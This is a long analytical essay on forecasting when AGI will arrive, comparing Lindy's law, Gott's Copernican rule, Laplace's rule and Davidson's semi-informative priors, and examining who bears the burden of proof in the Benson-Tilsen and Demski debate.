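Alexander then applies the rule to AI. The "scaling era", in which companies have improved models largely by making them bigger, is usually dated from 2019. The trend is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two more is 2/9, or 22%. He admits he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution would even mean in the case of AI.

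He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. Seven years is the median, but the mean is infinite, because under this formula very long lifetimes are common enough to raise the average without limit. A steeper Pareto distribution, in which doubling a lifetime quarters the chance of reaching it, has a mean of seven more years. But its median is just under three, and it gives the trend a 40% chance of ending within two. "About as long again" can therefore describe two quite different forecasts.

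### Waiting for a new paradigm

Many sceptics think language models can't become AGI and that researchers will first need a new paradigm. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander uses Lindy's law to estimate how long that should take. Researchers invented the transformer nine years ago, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years. The chance that it arrives within *s* years is *s* / (9 + *s*), which reaches 25% at three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% at a little over five years. So even someone who is sure that AGI needs such an advance should allow a one in four chance that the advance comes within three to five years.

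Alexander considers two reasons why the wait might be longer. The first is that researchers may already have found the easy ideas. He replies that fields also gain researchers as they grow, which has usually kept the time between advances about constant. The second is that it took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT. He thinks most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers to train a new kind of system at full size almost at once.

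His argument refutes the claim that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. But an advance as important as the transformer would produce AGI only if it supplied what current systems lack. If only one in three such advances would do that, a 25% chance of one gives about an 8% chance of AGI.

Alexander's own list of landmarks also has a long gap, from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. In 1976, his rule would have given a 25% chance of an equal advance within three years. The advance took 34 years, but the rule also gave a 21% chance of waiting at least that long. The rule spreads probability so widely that hardly any single outcome can count against it.

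He also makes an argument that fits poorly with his first. He says AI companies won't seriously pursue new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better, and that if progress stalls, they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, after which progress will resume. If he's right, the nine years since the transformer are a poor guide to how long a new paradigm will take, because companies had little need for a replacement during most of that time.

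### Which process is the status quo?

Lindy's law needs a start date, and AI progress has several plausible ones. Alexander mentions 2017 as another possible start for the period of dramatic improvement. The formula gives these results for 2026:

| Process, and the year it began | Age | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it ends within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faster trend on METR's chart (2024) | 2 years | 50% | 83% |
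| The scaling era (2019) | 7 years | 22% | 59% |
| Dramatic improvement, by the earlier date (2017) | 9 years | 18% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 11% | 38% |
| AI research without AGI (1956) | 70 years | 3% | 12.5% |

As Alexander himself words the rule, one should count a trend's age from the last time it changed shape. METR's and Epoch AI's results suggest that progress sped up in 2024, which would make the current trend only two years old. The rule would then give it an even chance of changing again by 2028, though the change could be another acceleration.

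The last row applies the rule to the absence of AGI. AI became a research field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since. By Lindy's law, the chance that someone builds it within the next ten years is 12.5%, and the median date is 2096.

Suppose someone believes that seven more years of the present trend would produce AGI. If she applies Lindy's law to the trend since 2019, AGI has at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. If she applies it to the absence of AGI, the chance is 7/77, or 9%. The rule favours whichever process she calls the status quo, so it can't settle an argument between people who disagree about whether the status quo is progress or the absence of AGI.

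Alexander could reply that the trend is a better guide because it measures how AI systems are improving, while the absence of AGI is a single fact that would be equally true a year or a century before AGI. That is a good reason to look at the trend, but it relies on knowing something about how AI develops, and the rule was meant for people who know nothing about that.

### Arriving at a random moment

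The usual justification for assuming that lifetimes follow a Pareto distribution is that we come across a process at a random point in its life. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott's account of how he thought of this at the Berlin Wall in 1969. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott reasoned that his visit had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half of its life. If a quarter of its life had passed, it had 24 years left, and if three quarters had passed, it had two years and eight months. The Wall came down 20 years later.

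Gott published the idea in *Nature* as *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Copernicus argued that the Earth has no special place in the universe, and Gott's principle is that we have no special place in time. If we observe a process at a random point in its life, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A process that has lasted *t* years will last more than *s* more years if that fraction is below *t* / (*t* + *s*), and the probability of this is also *t* / (*t* + *s*). This is the same formula as Lindy's law, but it apparently requires no assumption about how long such processes last.

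The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott's rule had to be wrong. It gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday an even chance of reaching 100 and a one in three chance of reaching 150. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs from people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it wouldn't live to twice its age. He also offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, so under the rule Gott would gain $3,000 on average from the six bets. Gott declined, saying the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the whole list. Caves would have won all six bets.

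Caves (2008) explains where the argument fails in a second paper, *Predicting future duration from present age*. About half of all dogs are in the first half of their lives. But once you know a dog is 12, you should estimate its remaining years from how long dogs live, and having met it at a random moment no longer helps.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose three in every four walls stand for 10 years and the fourth stands for 40. You come across one at random and learn that it is eight years old. A 40-year wall is four times as likely as a 10-year wall to be standing when you come by. But if it is standing, you are only a quarter as likely to find it in its ninth year, because it stands for four times as many years. The two effects cancel, so the chance that this is a 10-year wall is still 75%. That is also the chance that it comes down within two years, which Gott's rule puts at 20%.

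Caves shows that the effects cancel for any distribution of lifetimes. Someone who knows a process's age can therefore get Gott's rule only by assuming the Pareto form from the start. That form is special because it has no natural time scale, such as a dog's typical lifespan, so Caves concludes that the rule is reasonable only when nobody can identify such a scale.

Gott tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his *Nature* paper appeared, and he reports in *Space Longevity* that his 95% range was right for 94.55% of them. But he chose them without regard to how long they had been in office, so by Caves's reasoning he should have expected roughly this result even if the rule was badly wrong about new leaders and very old ones.

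Caves also applied Gott's rule to the Chicago Cubs' wait to win baseball's World Series, which had lasted a century by 2008. The rule gave them an even chance of waiting at least another 99 years. If each of the 30 clubs had the same chance of winning every year, the probability of a wait that long would be 3.5%. Caves pointed out that players and owners change much faster than once a century. The Cubs won in 2016. The forecast of 2096 for AGI has a similar weakness, because it gives research groups in 1960 and 2026 the same chance of success.

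AI progress has identifiable time scales as well. Investment can't grow 2.5-fold a year for six more years, however long it has already done so. People don't start wondering about AI at random moments, either. A commenter on Tom Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021) argues that the number of people asking when AGI will come is highest just before it does. If that number grows exponentially, half of them ask within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. The number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year in the two decades before 2019. If interest in timelines grew as fast, it would double every six and a half years, and AGI would probably be closer than that.

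This argument has the same flaw as Gott's. With the same growth rate, it would have given an estimate of six and a half years in 1990 and again in 2010. Most of the people who ever use it may turn out to be right, because most of them will live near the end. But we know that it is 2026, and the argument gives no reason to think that 2026 is near the end.

### Laplace's rule of succession

An older rule avoids random arrival. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that it has the same chance of rising each day, but that you don't know the chance and at first consider every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each sunrise then makes the high values more probable, and the chance of another is:

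(*N* + 1) / (*N* + 2)

You would get this answer by adding two imaginary days to the real ones, one with a sunrise and one without. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 80%.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, begins by applying Laplace's rule to AGI. It treats each year since 1956 as an attempt that either succeeds or fails. After *n* failed years, the rule puts the probability of success within the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). At the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed years, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/81, or about 20%. Lindy's law gives 16/80. The two rules nearly agree because, under both, a long wait implies that the yearly chance is probably low.

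Davidson thinks 20% is too high. Laplace's rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The result for those early years also depends on how long an attempt lasts. The 91% figure assumes one year, but the chance would be 83% if an attempt lasted two years and 99% if it lasted a month.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere defended Laplace's rule in a discussion with Davidson. He argued that the field's founders were that optimistic, having proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. He also calculated that after several decades it hardly matters whether an attempt lasts a day or a year. Davidson agreed with the second point, but replied that even the best examples he could find of fast, dramatic technological progress had taken more than 50 years on average.

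He also pointed out that someone who starts out more optimistic about AGI can end up less optimistic after years of failure. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses Laplace's rule. Because the rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the first year, 64 years of failure since 1956 raise their probability that AGI is impossible above 90% and lower their chance of AGI by 2036 below 2%. If they had given the first year a 1% chance instead, the same failures would have raised the probability that AGI is impossible to only 29%, and their chance of AGI by 2036 would be 6.3%.

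### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but chooses a more realistic chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in his main version the probability of success within *m* more years, after *n* failures, is:

*m* / (*N* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule. A larger *N* gives Lindy's law with *N* − 1 years added to the process's age. For example, a first-year chance of 1/300 is equivalent to assuming that 299 years of research had already failed by 1956.

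He bases *N* on how hard comparable things have been. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields reached, with a median time of 75 years, and allows for the goals that nobody reached. He also uses the rate at which mathematicians solve famous conjectures, about one in 170 each year, and the rarity of inventions that transform society. He calls all of these arguments fairly weak, but they lead him to a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 16/379, or 4.2%. The 64 years of failure barely matter, since they only reduce the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

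He calls the result "semi-informative" because it uses some general knowledge but nothing about what AI systems can do. He imagines someone isolated since 1956 who receives one message a year with the number of AI researchers, the amount of computing they used, and the news that nobody has built AGI.

Such a person might not count attempts in years, because a year with thousands of researchers offers more chances than a year with ten. Davidson therefore tries two other definitions of an attempt. The first is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have done on AI, and the second is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system.

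| What counts as an attempt | AGI by 2036, low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The later rows are higher because AI has been growing unusually fast. Davidson assumed that AI research grew by 11% a year, while US research as a whole had grown by about 4%. Computing grew faster still, because chips became cheaper and companies spent more on them. He also considered starting the count in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain first became affordable. That removes most of the failures and raises the high figures to 12%, 25% and 28%.

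To combine these results, Davidson gives each definition of an attempt a starting weight of 30% and gives the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights because AGI had not arrived by 2020. His central estimates are 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky reports the 2060 figure as about 13% in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The ranges are wide: 1% to 18% for 2036, 3% to 25% for 2060, and 5% to 35% for 2100. Of the 20 percentage points for the century, 8 fall before 2036, because Davidson expects the number of researchers and the amount of computing to grow fastest in that period.

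An obvious objection is that the yearly chance of AGI was never constant. Nobody could have built it in 1957, because many things had to come first. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps, and after a few decades these models gave yearly chances within a factor of two of the simpler model's. The results are close because the person in isolation doesn't know how many steps remain, and for all she knows it is only one. Knowing the number would matter a great deal. If exactly three unrelated problems remained in 2020, all unsolved since 1956, Laplace's rule would give each a 20% chance of being solved by 2036, and the chance of solving all three would be 0.8%.

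Davidson also warns against relying on Lindy's law. If a building has stood for a month, nobody should expect it to come down in another month, because most buildings last for decades. For AI, this objection could support either shorter or longer AGI timelines. Lindy's law predicts the end of AI progress too soon if trends in technology usually last for decades, but it predicts AGI too soon if ambitious research usually takes a century or more.

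### From a prior to a forecast

These rules disagree, but each gives a forecaster a starting probability. She can then use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the evidence about actual AI systems would have to be to bring her to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036. The next table gives the required likelihood ratios.

| Starting point | AGI by 2036 | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Lindy's law since 1956, used in 2026 | 12.5% | 7 |
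| Davidson's central estimate, from 2020 | 8% | 11.5 |
| The same, after no AGI by 2025 | 4.6% | 21 |
| Davidson's calendar years (1/300), used in 2026 | 2.6% | 37 |

The starting point matters, but evidence can outweigh it. Suppose the forecaster starts at 4.6% and judges that METR's results are three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. Her probability rises to 13%. A second, unrelated piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 30%. If she had started at 12.5%, the same two pieces would have raised it to 56%.

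Karnofsky uses Davidson's estimates this way. Going from Davidson's 13% to his own forecast of about 50% by 2060 takes evidence nearly seven times as likely if AI on that scale is coming by then as if it isn't. He doesn't consider the gap between the two forecasts very large.

The forecaster has to keep track of what her prior already includes. If she starts from the 15% that Davidson gets by counting increases in computing, she can't treat the growth in computing as a further reason to expect AGI. She can still use test results, because Davidson deliberately left them out. In 2021, he thought such evidence would lower the chance of AGI in the next few years, since the best systems of the time were nowhere near it.

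## Who bears the burden of proof

A forecaster with a starting probability can work out how much evidence she needs to reach a given conclusion. But people arguing about AGI seldom compare starting probabilities. More often they say that the other side has the burden of proof, and that their own view stands until the other side meets it. The idea comes from law, where a rule settles in advance who has the burden.

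### The burden in court and in conversation

The philosopher Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, defines the burden as the strength of argument one side needs to reasonably persuade the other. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) gives a simple example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. In it, A owns some property and wants M to invest in it, while B wants M to keep his money. M will invest only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable. If nobody says anything, M keeps his money and B gets his way, so A has the burden of proof, which Wigmore called the risk of nonpersuasion.

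Lawyers use the phrase for several different things:

- The burden of persuasion settles who loses an issue if the evidence is balanced at the end, as Prakken and Sartor put it in their work on legal reasoning. It stays with the same party throughout a trial.
- The burden of production settles who has to offer evidence on an issue at a given point in the trial.
- The tactical burden lies with whoever would probably lose if the argument stopped now. It can change hands with every new piece of evidence.

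The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew a similar distinction for ordinary argument in *Dialectics* (1977). Whoever makes the opening claim keeps the burden of proving it throughout, while the burden of answering the latest objection shifts between the two sides.

In the dispute over AGI, the tactical burden shifts from one side to the other with each new argument. When someone shows that the time horizon has been doubling every four months, a sceptic has to respond. If she points out that a program can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, the other side has to show that AI is also improving at work that a program can't check. But no judge has decided which side loses if both run out of arguments. A reader who found the evidence perfectly balanced would have to agree with Alexander if sceptics have the burden of persuasion, and with Benson-Tilsen if people with short timelines have it.

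People have good reason to argue over who bears the burden of proof, because the side without it doesn't have to prove anything. Walton cites Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century writer on rhetoric, who compared someone who forgets to insist on his opponent's burden to an army that leaves a fort it could have held and loses in the open field.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, doubt that the legal concept belongs in most discussions. A court has to reach a decision, so it needs a threshold such as "reasonable doubt". People in a discussion often want only to become more or less sure of something, in which case passing a threshold may not matter. Someone who raises her probability of AGI by 2036 from 10% to 25% may have learned a great deal, even though nobody has proved anything to her. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*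 defends the comparison with law on the grounds that legal and everyday arguments have much the same structure. But it accepts that when people deliberate about what to do, nobody has a burden until somebody makes a proposal.

### The burden as a likelihood ratio

In Bayesian terms, a person's burden of proof is the likelihood ratio needed to move from her prior to the probability she asserts. For example, Lindy's law gave a 12.5% chance of AGI by 2036 in the previous section, and raising that to 50% requires a ratio of 7. The next table gives the ratios for other claims from the same prior.

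| Probability asserted | Likelihood ratio needed | Direction of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | Against AGI by 2036 |
| 5% | 2.7 | Against |
| 12.5% | 1 | None needed |
| 25% | 2.3 | For |
| 50% | 7 | For |
| 95% | 133 | For |

Unlike the legal burden of proof, this burden can fall on both sides at once. A sceptic who puts AGI by 2036 at 1% needs evidence twice as strong as someone who puts it at 50% does, though she may think she is making no claim. The burden also grows gradually, so nobody has to decide what counts as proof.

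But the table depends on its starting point. Someone who starts at 2.6%, one of the figures Davidson's method gives, needs a ratio of only 2.6 to assert 1% and 37 to assert 50%. The argument over who has the burden of proof then becomes an argument over which prior to use. That is an improvement, because people can give reasons for a prior, while saying "the burden is on you" usually ends the discussion.

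### When a lack of evidence counts

People often use the burden of proof to argue that a claim is false because nobody has proved it, or true because nobody has disproved it. Logic textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and classify it as a fallacy. Yet scientists often draw conclusions from negative results. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that some arguments of this kind are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. They and Hatice Bayindir later published experimental evidence for this account.

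In Walton's example, an investigation finds no evidence that a man called Bob is a Soviet spy. What this proves depends on how thorough the investigation was. Suppose the chance that Bob is a spy was 10% beforehand, and the investigators never find evidence against innocent people. If they catch nine spies in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If they catch only one in ten, the chance is still about 9%.

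The same test applies to AGI. The fact that nobody has found a hard limit on current methods is decent evidence against limits that people would have noticed by now, such as a chip shortage, because AI companies watch for those constantly. It does little to rule out a missing ability that no benchmark measures. The lack of a proof that current methods will reach AGI is even weaker evidence that AGI is far off, since nobody would expect to have such a proof in 2026 even if AGI were four years away.

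Walton adds a case in which the same lack of records helps only one side. A customer says that a dry cleaner lost her dress, but she has no receipt, and the cleaner's books contain no record of it. The judge finds for the cleaner because customers normally get receipts, so the court expects her to have one. It would have been a bad argument for her to say that the cleaner couldn't prove she *hadn't* brought in a dress. People in the AGI debate have no such agreement about which side should have to produce evidence.

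### "That's too wild"

Many people think the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts AGI soon, because the prediction is so extraordinary. Karnofsky had this reaction himself, and in 2021 he tried to work out what might justify it and how strong the evidence would have to be to overcome it. He looked for simple facts that would provide a prior for transformative AI, as they do for start-ups. When a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, we may not find any flaw in her plan, but we know that hardly any of the many start-ups become Google. That fact provides a prior, and she has to explain what makes her company different.

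The least favorable one he found concerns history as a whole. He gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in one sense or another, mainly because of AI. But there are many centuries, and at most one can be the most important. The table shows how strong the evidence would have to be to reach even 15%, depending on which centuries one counts.

| Centuries she counts | Prior for this one | Ratio needed for 15% |
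|---|---|---|
| All those of a civilisation lasting billions of years | 1 in 10 million | 1.8 million |
| Humanity's past, and a future of the same length | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 to 180 |
| The next 1,000, one of which launches a civilisation across the galaxy | 1 in 1,000 | 180 |
| The next 80 | 1 in 80 | 14 |

Karnofsky preferred a prior of about 1 in 1,000, because humans are very early if they have billions of years ahead, and whatever sets the course for those years probably happens near the start. That still left a gap of roughly a hundredfold, which he narrowed by pointing to other ways the present is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and he estimated that it can't keep growing at its current rate for more than another 80 centuries. The last row isn't his, but it follows if the decisive change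 has to come while that growth lasts. The burden of proof therefore ranges from very heavy to quite ordinary, depending on how one counts. This makes the argument from the number of centuries much weaker than it looks, but it still shows that "most important century" needs more support than "AGI by 2060".

For the date alone, Karnofsky used Davidson's semi-informative priors. Moving from those priors to his own forecasts for 2036, 2060 and 2100 requires ratios of at least 1.3, nearly 7, and 8. He concluded that the burden was moderate, and that a careful estimate could meet it even if it involved a lot of guesswork.

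The objection to early dates that Karnofsky took most seriously comes from economics. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries. At 3% it doubles every 23 years, whereas AI that automated science might make it double every year. If such a change were about to happen, growth should arguably be speeding up already, and in rich countries it wasn't. Karnofsky called this a reasonable view and said it made him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036.

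For later dates, Karnofsky had an answer to the claim that "the economy never changes that fast." Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and the steady growth of the past two centuries may be a pause. One study that extended the longer pattern projected explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another found both explosive growth and stagnation plausible. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, produced both studies. He didn't treat the first as a forecast, and he used the two only to show that the claim describes a short stretch of history.

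Another weakness in the economic objection is that it assumes AGI would make the economy grow much faster, which many economists don't expect. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists considered a scenario in which AI outperforms the best people at research, coding and leadership by 2030. They still projected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults working or looking for work, compared with 61% today. If they are right, AGI can arrive without any break from past economic trends, so those trends are no reason to doubt it. It is quite possible, though, that they are wrong because they haven't thought the scenario through, in which case AGI would bring such a break and the objection still has some force.

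A review that Karnofsky cites found only partial support for the claim that people have always expected AI to arrive soon. Expectations were highest between 1956 and 1973, and afterwards few experts spoke of achieving human-level AI in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. This single long period of mistaken optimism about human-level AI is a reason for caution, but a much weaker one than an unbroken series of failed predictions would be.

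Expert opinion offers a more direct argument. A reader of AI policy researcher Helen Toner's newsletter objected that the burden is still on people with short timelines, citing a 2025 survey in which 76% of AI researchers didn't believe that current approaches would achieve AGI. The reader added that skilled forecasters had stayed sceptical even after hearing the arguments. This is real evidence for anyone who can't judge the technical questions. But researchers who doubt current approaches could still expect AGI soon, because companies may change their approach, as they have before. Researchers' forecasts have also been moving earlier, so the 2025 survey is weaker evidence now than when it came out.

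### A break in the trend

The opposite view is that AI has been improving quickly, so anyone who says progress will stop must explain why. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander asks sceptics who have a model of AI progress whether it includes expected growth in data centres and algorithms, and where they think existing models, such as the AI Futures Project's, go wrong. He asks sceptics without a model why they don't just use Lindy's law.

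He directs this demand at people who claim that AI will *never* reach some worrying level, which is fair, since "never" is a very confident claim. It works less well against a sceptic who gives AGI by 2036 a 20% chance. She can think the trend will probably continue and still doubt that it leads to AGI. A model of data centres wouldn't help her work out whether it does.

Some people now argue against very long timelines on conservative grounds. They distrust speculation and want forecasts to rest on clear measurements, as climate forecasts rest on temperature. This attitude used to favour long timelines, because there was so little evidence on which to base a forecast of AGI. A well-known forecast from 2020 compared the computing used to train AI systems with the computing done by the brain. Its median was around 2052, but it could shift by decades depending on which biological process one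 chose for the comparison. METR's measurements require fewer assumptions, and AI companies' revenue requires fewer still, because it shows what customers pay. On this view, revenue growth may still slow dramatically, but a very long timeline is no longer the cautious position, because it depends on speculating that this will happen.

This argument is right that the evidence has changed. Someone who dismissed AGI forecasts in 2015 for lack of data can't give the same reason in 2026. But revenue has its own problems as evidence, and asking for measurements doesn't settle which ones to extrapolate. There are good figures for both world output and Anthropic's revenue, but they can't both keep growing at their recent rates for another six years, so at least one trend has to break. If the burden of proof falls on whoever predicts a break, it therefore falls on everyone who forecasts far enough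 ahead.

Over shorter periods, both trends can continue, and the rule works better. In 1995, someone who expected Moore's law to end within two years would have needed a good reason. But a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, so it was already possible to see roughly where the trend would have to end, and someone who expected it to continue indefinitely would have needed a good reason too. Similarly, someone who expects AI's time horizon to stop doubling next year has more to explain than someone who expects the doubling to continue. Both would need evidence beyond the trend to support a prediction about whether AI will be running companies in 2036.

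### Whether there is any default

Perhaps nobody bears the burden of proof, because there is no standard forecast to depart from. One reader took this view in response to *Against AGI timelines*, an essay in which Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the history of technology shows one can't predict when technologies like AGI will arrive. The reader agreed with most of the essay, including that the arguments for long timelines are as sketchy as those for short ones, but he didn't accept that people should therefore stop giving probabilities. He disagrees with people who put more than 80% on AGI within ten years, but without a standard forecast to compare theirs with, he doesn't call them overconfident.

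He is right that nobody has established a single default. The rules in the previous section put the probability of AGI within ten years anywhere from 2.6% to more than 50%, depending on what one counts as the process that continues. Raising that probability to 80% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 150 starting from 2.6%, 28 from 12.5%, and 4 from 50%. All of these ratios are above 1, so she needs some evidence whichever of these starting points she uses. The lack of an agreed prior doesn't mean that every forecast is equally reasonable.

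Landau-Taylor himself is more radical and would have people suspend judgement about when AGI will arrive. Spaceflight, which readers of the essay discussed, gives his view some support, because early engineers described some machines that were later built and many that never were. One critic replied that people knew at the time that the abandoned designs would cost far too much, which suggests that forecasters could have done better than guess. Another thought that the essay makes a good case against certainty but not against trying to forecast.

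The usual objection to suspending judgement is that people have to act anyway. If a student begins ten years of medical training, but would have refused had she been sure that AI would be able to do a doctor's job within five years, she is acting as though that is fairly unlikely, even if she says that nobody knows when it will happen. Her choice may show only that she puts the chance below 60%, and she can honestly decline to be more precise. A wide range like this expresses Landau-Taylor's doubt better than silence does, because other people can tell what it rules out.

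### More confidence needs more evidence

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen holds that the burden of proof grows with confidence. In his debate with Demski, the figure under discussion was a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. Benson-Tilsen said he would have disagreed with 15% too, but wouldn't have found it so strange. Moving from 4%, the most he would allow for the companies' current work, to 15% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4, while moving from 4% to 60% requires a ratio of 36.

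He argues for starting low roughly as follows. General intelligence probably requires several ideas about how to build it. Computers don't contain those ideas by chance, any more than a pile of steel happens to be a bridge. There is no strong evidence that researchers already have all or most of them. So people should regard themselves as fairly uninformed about when AGI will come, and spread their probability over a long period.

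Benson-Tilsen's last step, from "uninformed" to "long", needs more support than he gives it. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the next 20 years is also quite uninformed, and she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten. To conclude that timelines are long, he has to assume that missing ideas of this kind usually take many decades to find. He does believe this, and in his post on when AGI will come, he describes such ideas as depending on rare great thinkers, with one insight often having to wait for another. He also claims that humanity doesn't yet have enough ideas to make AGI, though he doesn't hold this very strongly. These are claims about the world too, so he also has a burden of proof, but a lighter one because he is less sure.

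Elsewhere, he quantifies the burden with an example. Suppose you once gave 80% to AGI being more than 15 years away. Five years later, you give 50% to AGI within ten years. Both statements divide the future at the same date, so your probability for the later period has fallen from 80% to 50%. He says you must have discarded at least 60% of your original probability.

You began with 20 points on the early period and 80 on the late one. Evidence can only remove points, and you then scale up what is left to 100%. To end with equal amounts, you have to cut the late period to at most 20 points. That removes 60 of the original 100 points, which is Benson-Tilsen's figure, but it is three quarters of what you had on the late period.

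The true figure is higher because five years have passed without AGI. If you had spread your 20 early points evenly over the 15 years, those five years removed a third of them, leaving about 13. To make early and late equally likely, you then have to cut your late points from 80 to 13, a reduction of five sixths. By Bayes' rule, the evidence about AI must have been six times as likely if AGI was coming early as if it was coming late.

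Losing five sixths of all long timelines is less dramatic than it sounds, because it takes a likelihood ratio of only six. Two unrelated pieces of evidence, each two and a half times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not, would be enough. So Benson-Tilsen's arithmetic is a good reason to ask what the evidence was, but it doesn't show that nobody could have had it. He has updated as well. He says he would have given less than 2% to AGI within the next five or ten years if asked ten or twenty years ago, and now gives about 5%, which takes a ratio of at least 2.6.

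His opponent accepted the question and thought he had already answered it. His main evidence was that AI agents could do almost all the mental work people do, weighted by the time people spend on it, or would be able to after a few more doublings of the time horizon. He also thought the agents' problem-solving ability came mostly from training on tasks with checkable answers, so they weren't just repeating what people had written.

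Benson-Tilsen remained unpersuaded for several reasons. AI systems need vastly more examples than people do to learn something, which suggested to him that they lack much of what makes people intelligent. Skill at technical tasks has also turned out to have less to do with general intelligence than nearly everyone expected. He could imagine AI speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.5 or 2, but not by much more. If AI did half of the work instantly and people still had to do the other half, the whole would go only twice as fast. He also thought the research that AI speeds up hadn't been producing the ideas AGI needs.

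At one point he suggested that his opponent didn't really think AGI was close, and was counting on AI to attract money and people who would eventually find the missing ideas. His opponent rejected this, saying he would be much less inclined to expect a sudden takeoff within ten years if he thought researchers were far from AI that could automate scientific discovery. That left them with the much narrower question of why METR's results should mean that the necessary ideas already exist.

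In his exchange with Benson-Tilsen, Demski also cited the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in which researchers train language models on about as much text as a child hears or reads. Some of the models reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, so the need for huge amounts of data may not be permanent. Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2's level is far below that of today's models. Another of Demski's examples was an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed piece of code and could sometimes write out the code. Demski saw a little bit of creativity in this, while Benson-Tilsen thought the model was attaching a label to a concept it already had.

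When asked again what he saw that made him so confident, Demski compared himself and Benson-Tilsen to two people looking at a distant object. One thinks it is a truck and the other thinks it is a grain silo, and it doesn't help for the first to keep asking "What do you think you see?" She could ask where he thinks the top of the silo is, or point out the wheels. Demski also said that he was only trying to describe his view, and didn't think anything he had said should convince Benson-Tilsen. A person can hold a belief without taking on the job of persuading others, but then a listener who hasn't seen what Demski has seen has little reason to change their view as much as he did.

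### Enough to believe and enough to prepare

People sometimes need much less evidence to act on a possibility than to believe it. In Walton's example, a man picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He has no evidence that it is, but he should handle it as though it were, because being careful takes almost no effort and a mistake could kill somebody.

In general, a precaution is worth taking if:

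probability of the event > cost of the precaution / loss it would prevent

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on a plan that would prevent $200 billion of damage if AGI arrived within five years, and would be useless otherwise. The plan is worth the money if the probability of AGI arriving in that time is above 0.5%. An official who thinks the probability is 2% should approve the plan, although she would be right to call AGI within five years very unlikely. In Wigmore's terms, the plan's supporters still have to persuade her, but only that the probability is above 0.5%.

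*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that people should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within five years, and that this is enough to justify caution and research. A critic responds that the probability for any single decade should start far below 1%, because superintelligence could arrive in any of so many decades, and that there is little or no evidence to raise it. But dividing the probability equally puts each decade well below 1% only if the period covered is much longer than a thousand years. That gives the 2020s the same probability as any decade of the thirtieth century, even though companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on building such systems.

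Once the probability is well above the threshold, further changes in the forecast don't affect the decision. *Enough about AI timelines we already know what we need to* makes this point on behalf of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. It argues that if a plan is good whether AGI is three years away or fifteen, its supporters don't need to follow every update, and that a plan that depends on every update is probably too fragile. It accepts that a careful forecast can be useful for planning one's own work and getting other people's attention.

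Benson-Tilsen asks for more proof of short timelines than almost anyone in the debate. But he also thinks AI companies should stop at once, because he considers even a roughly one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everybody far too high.

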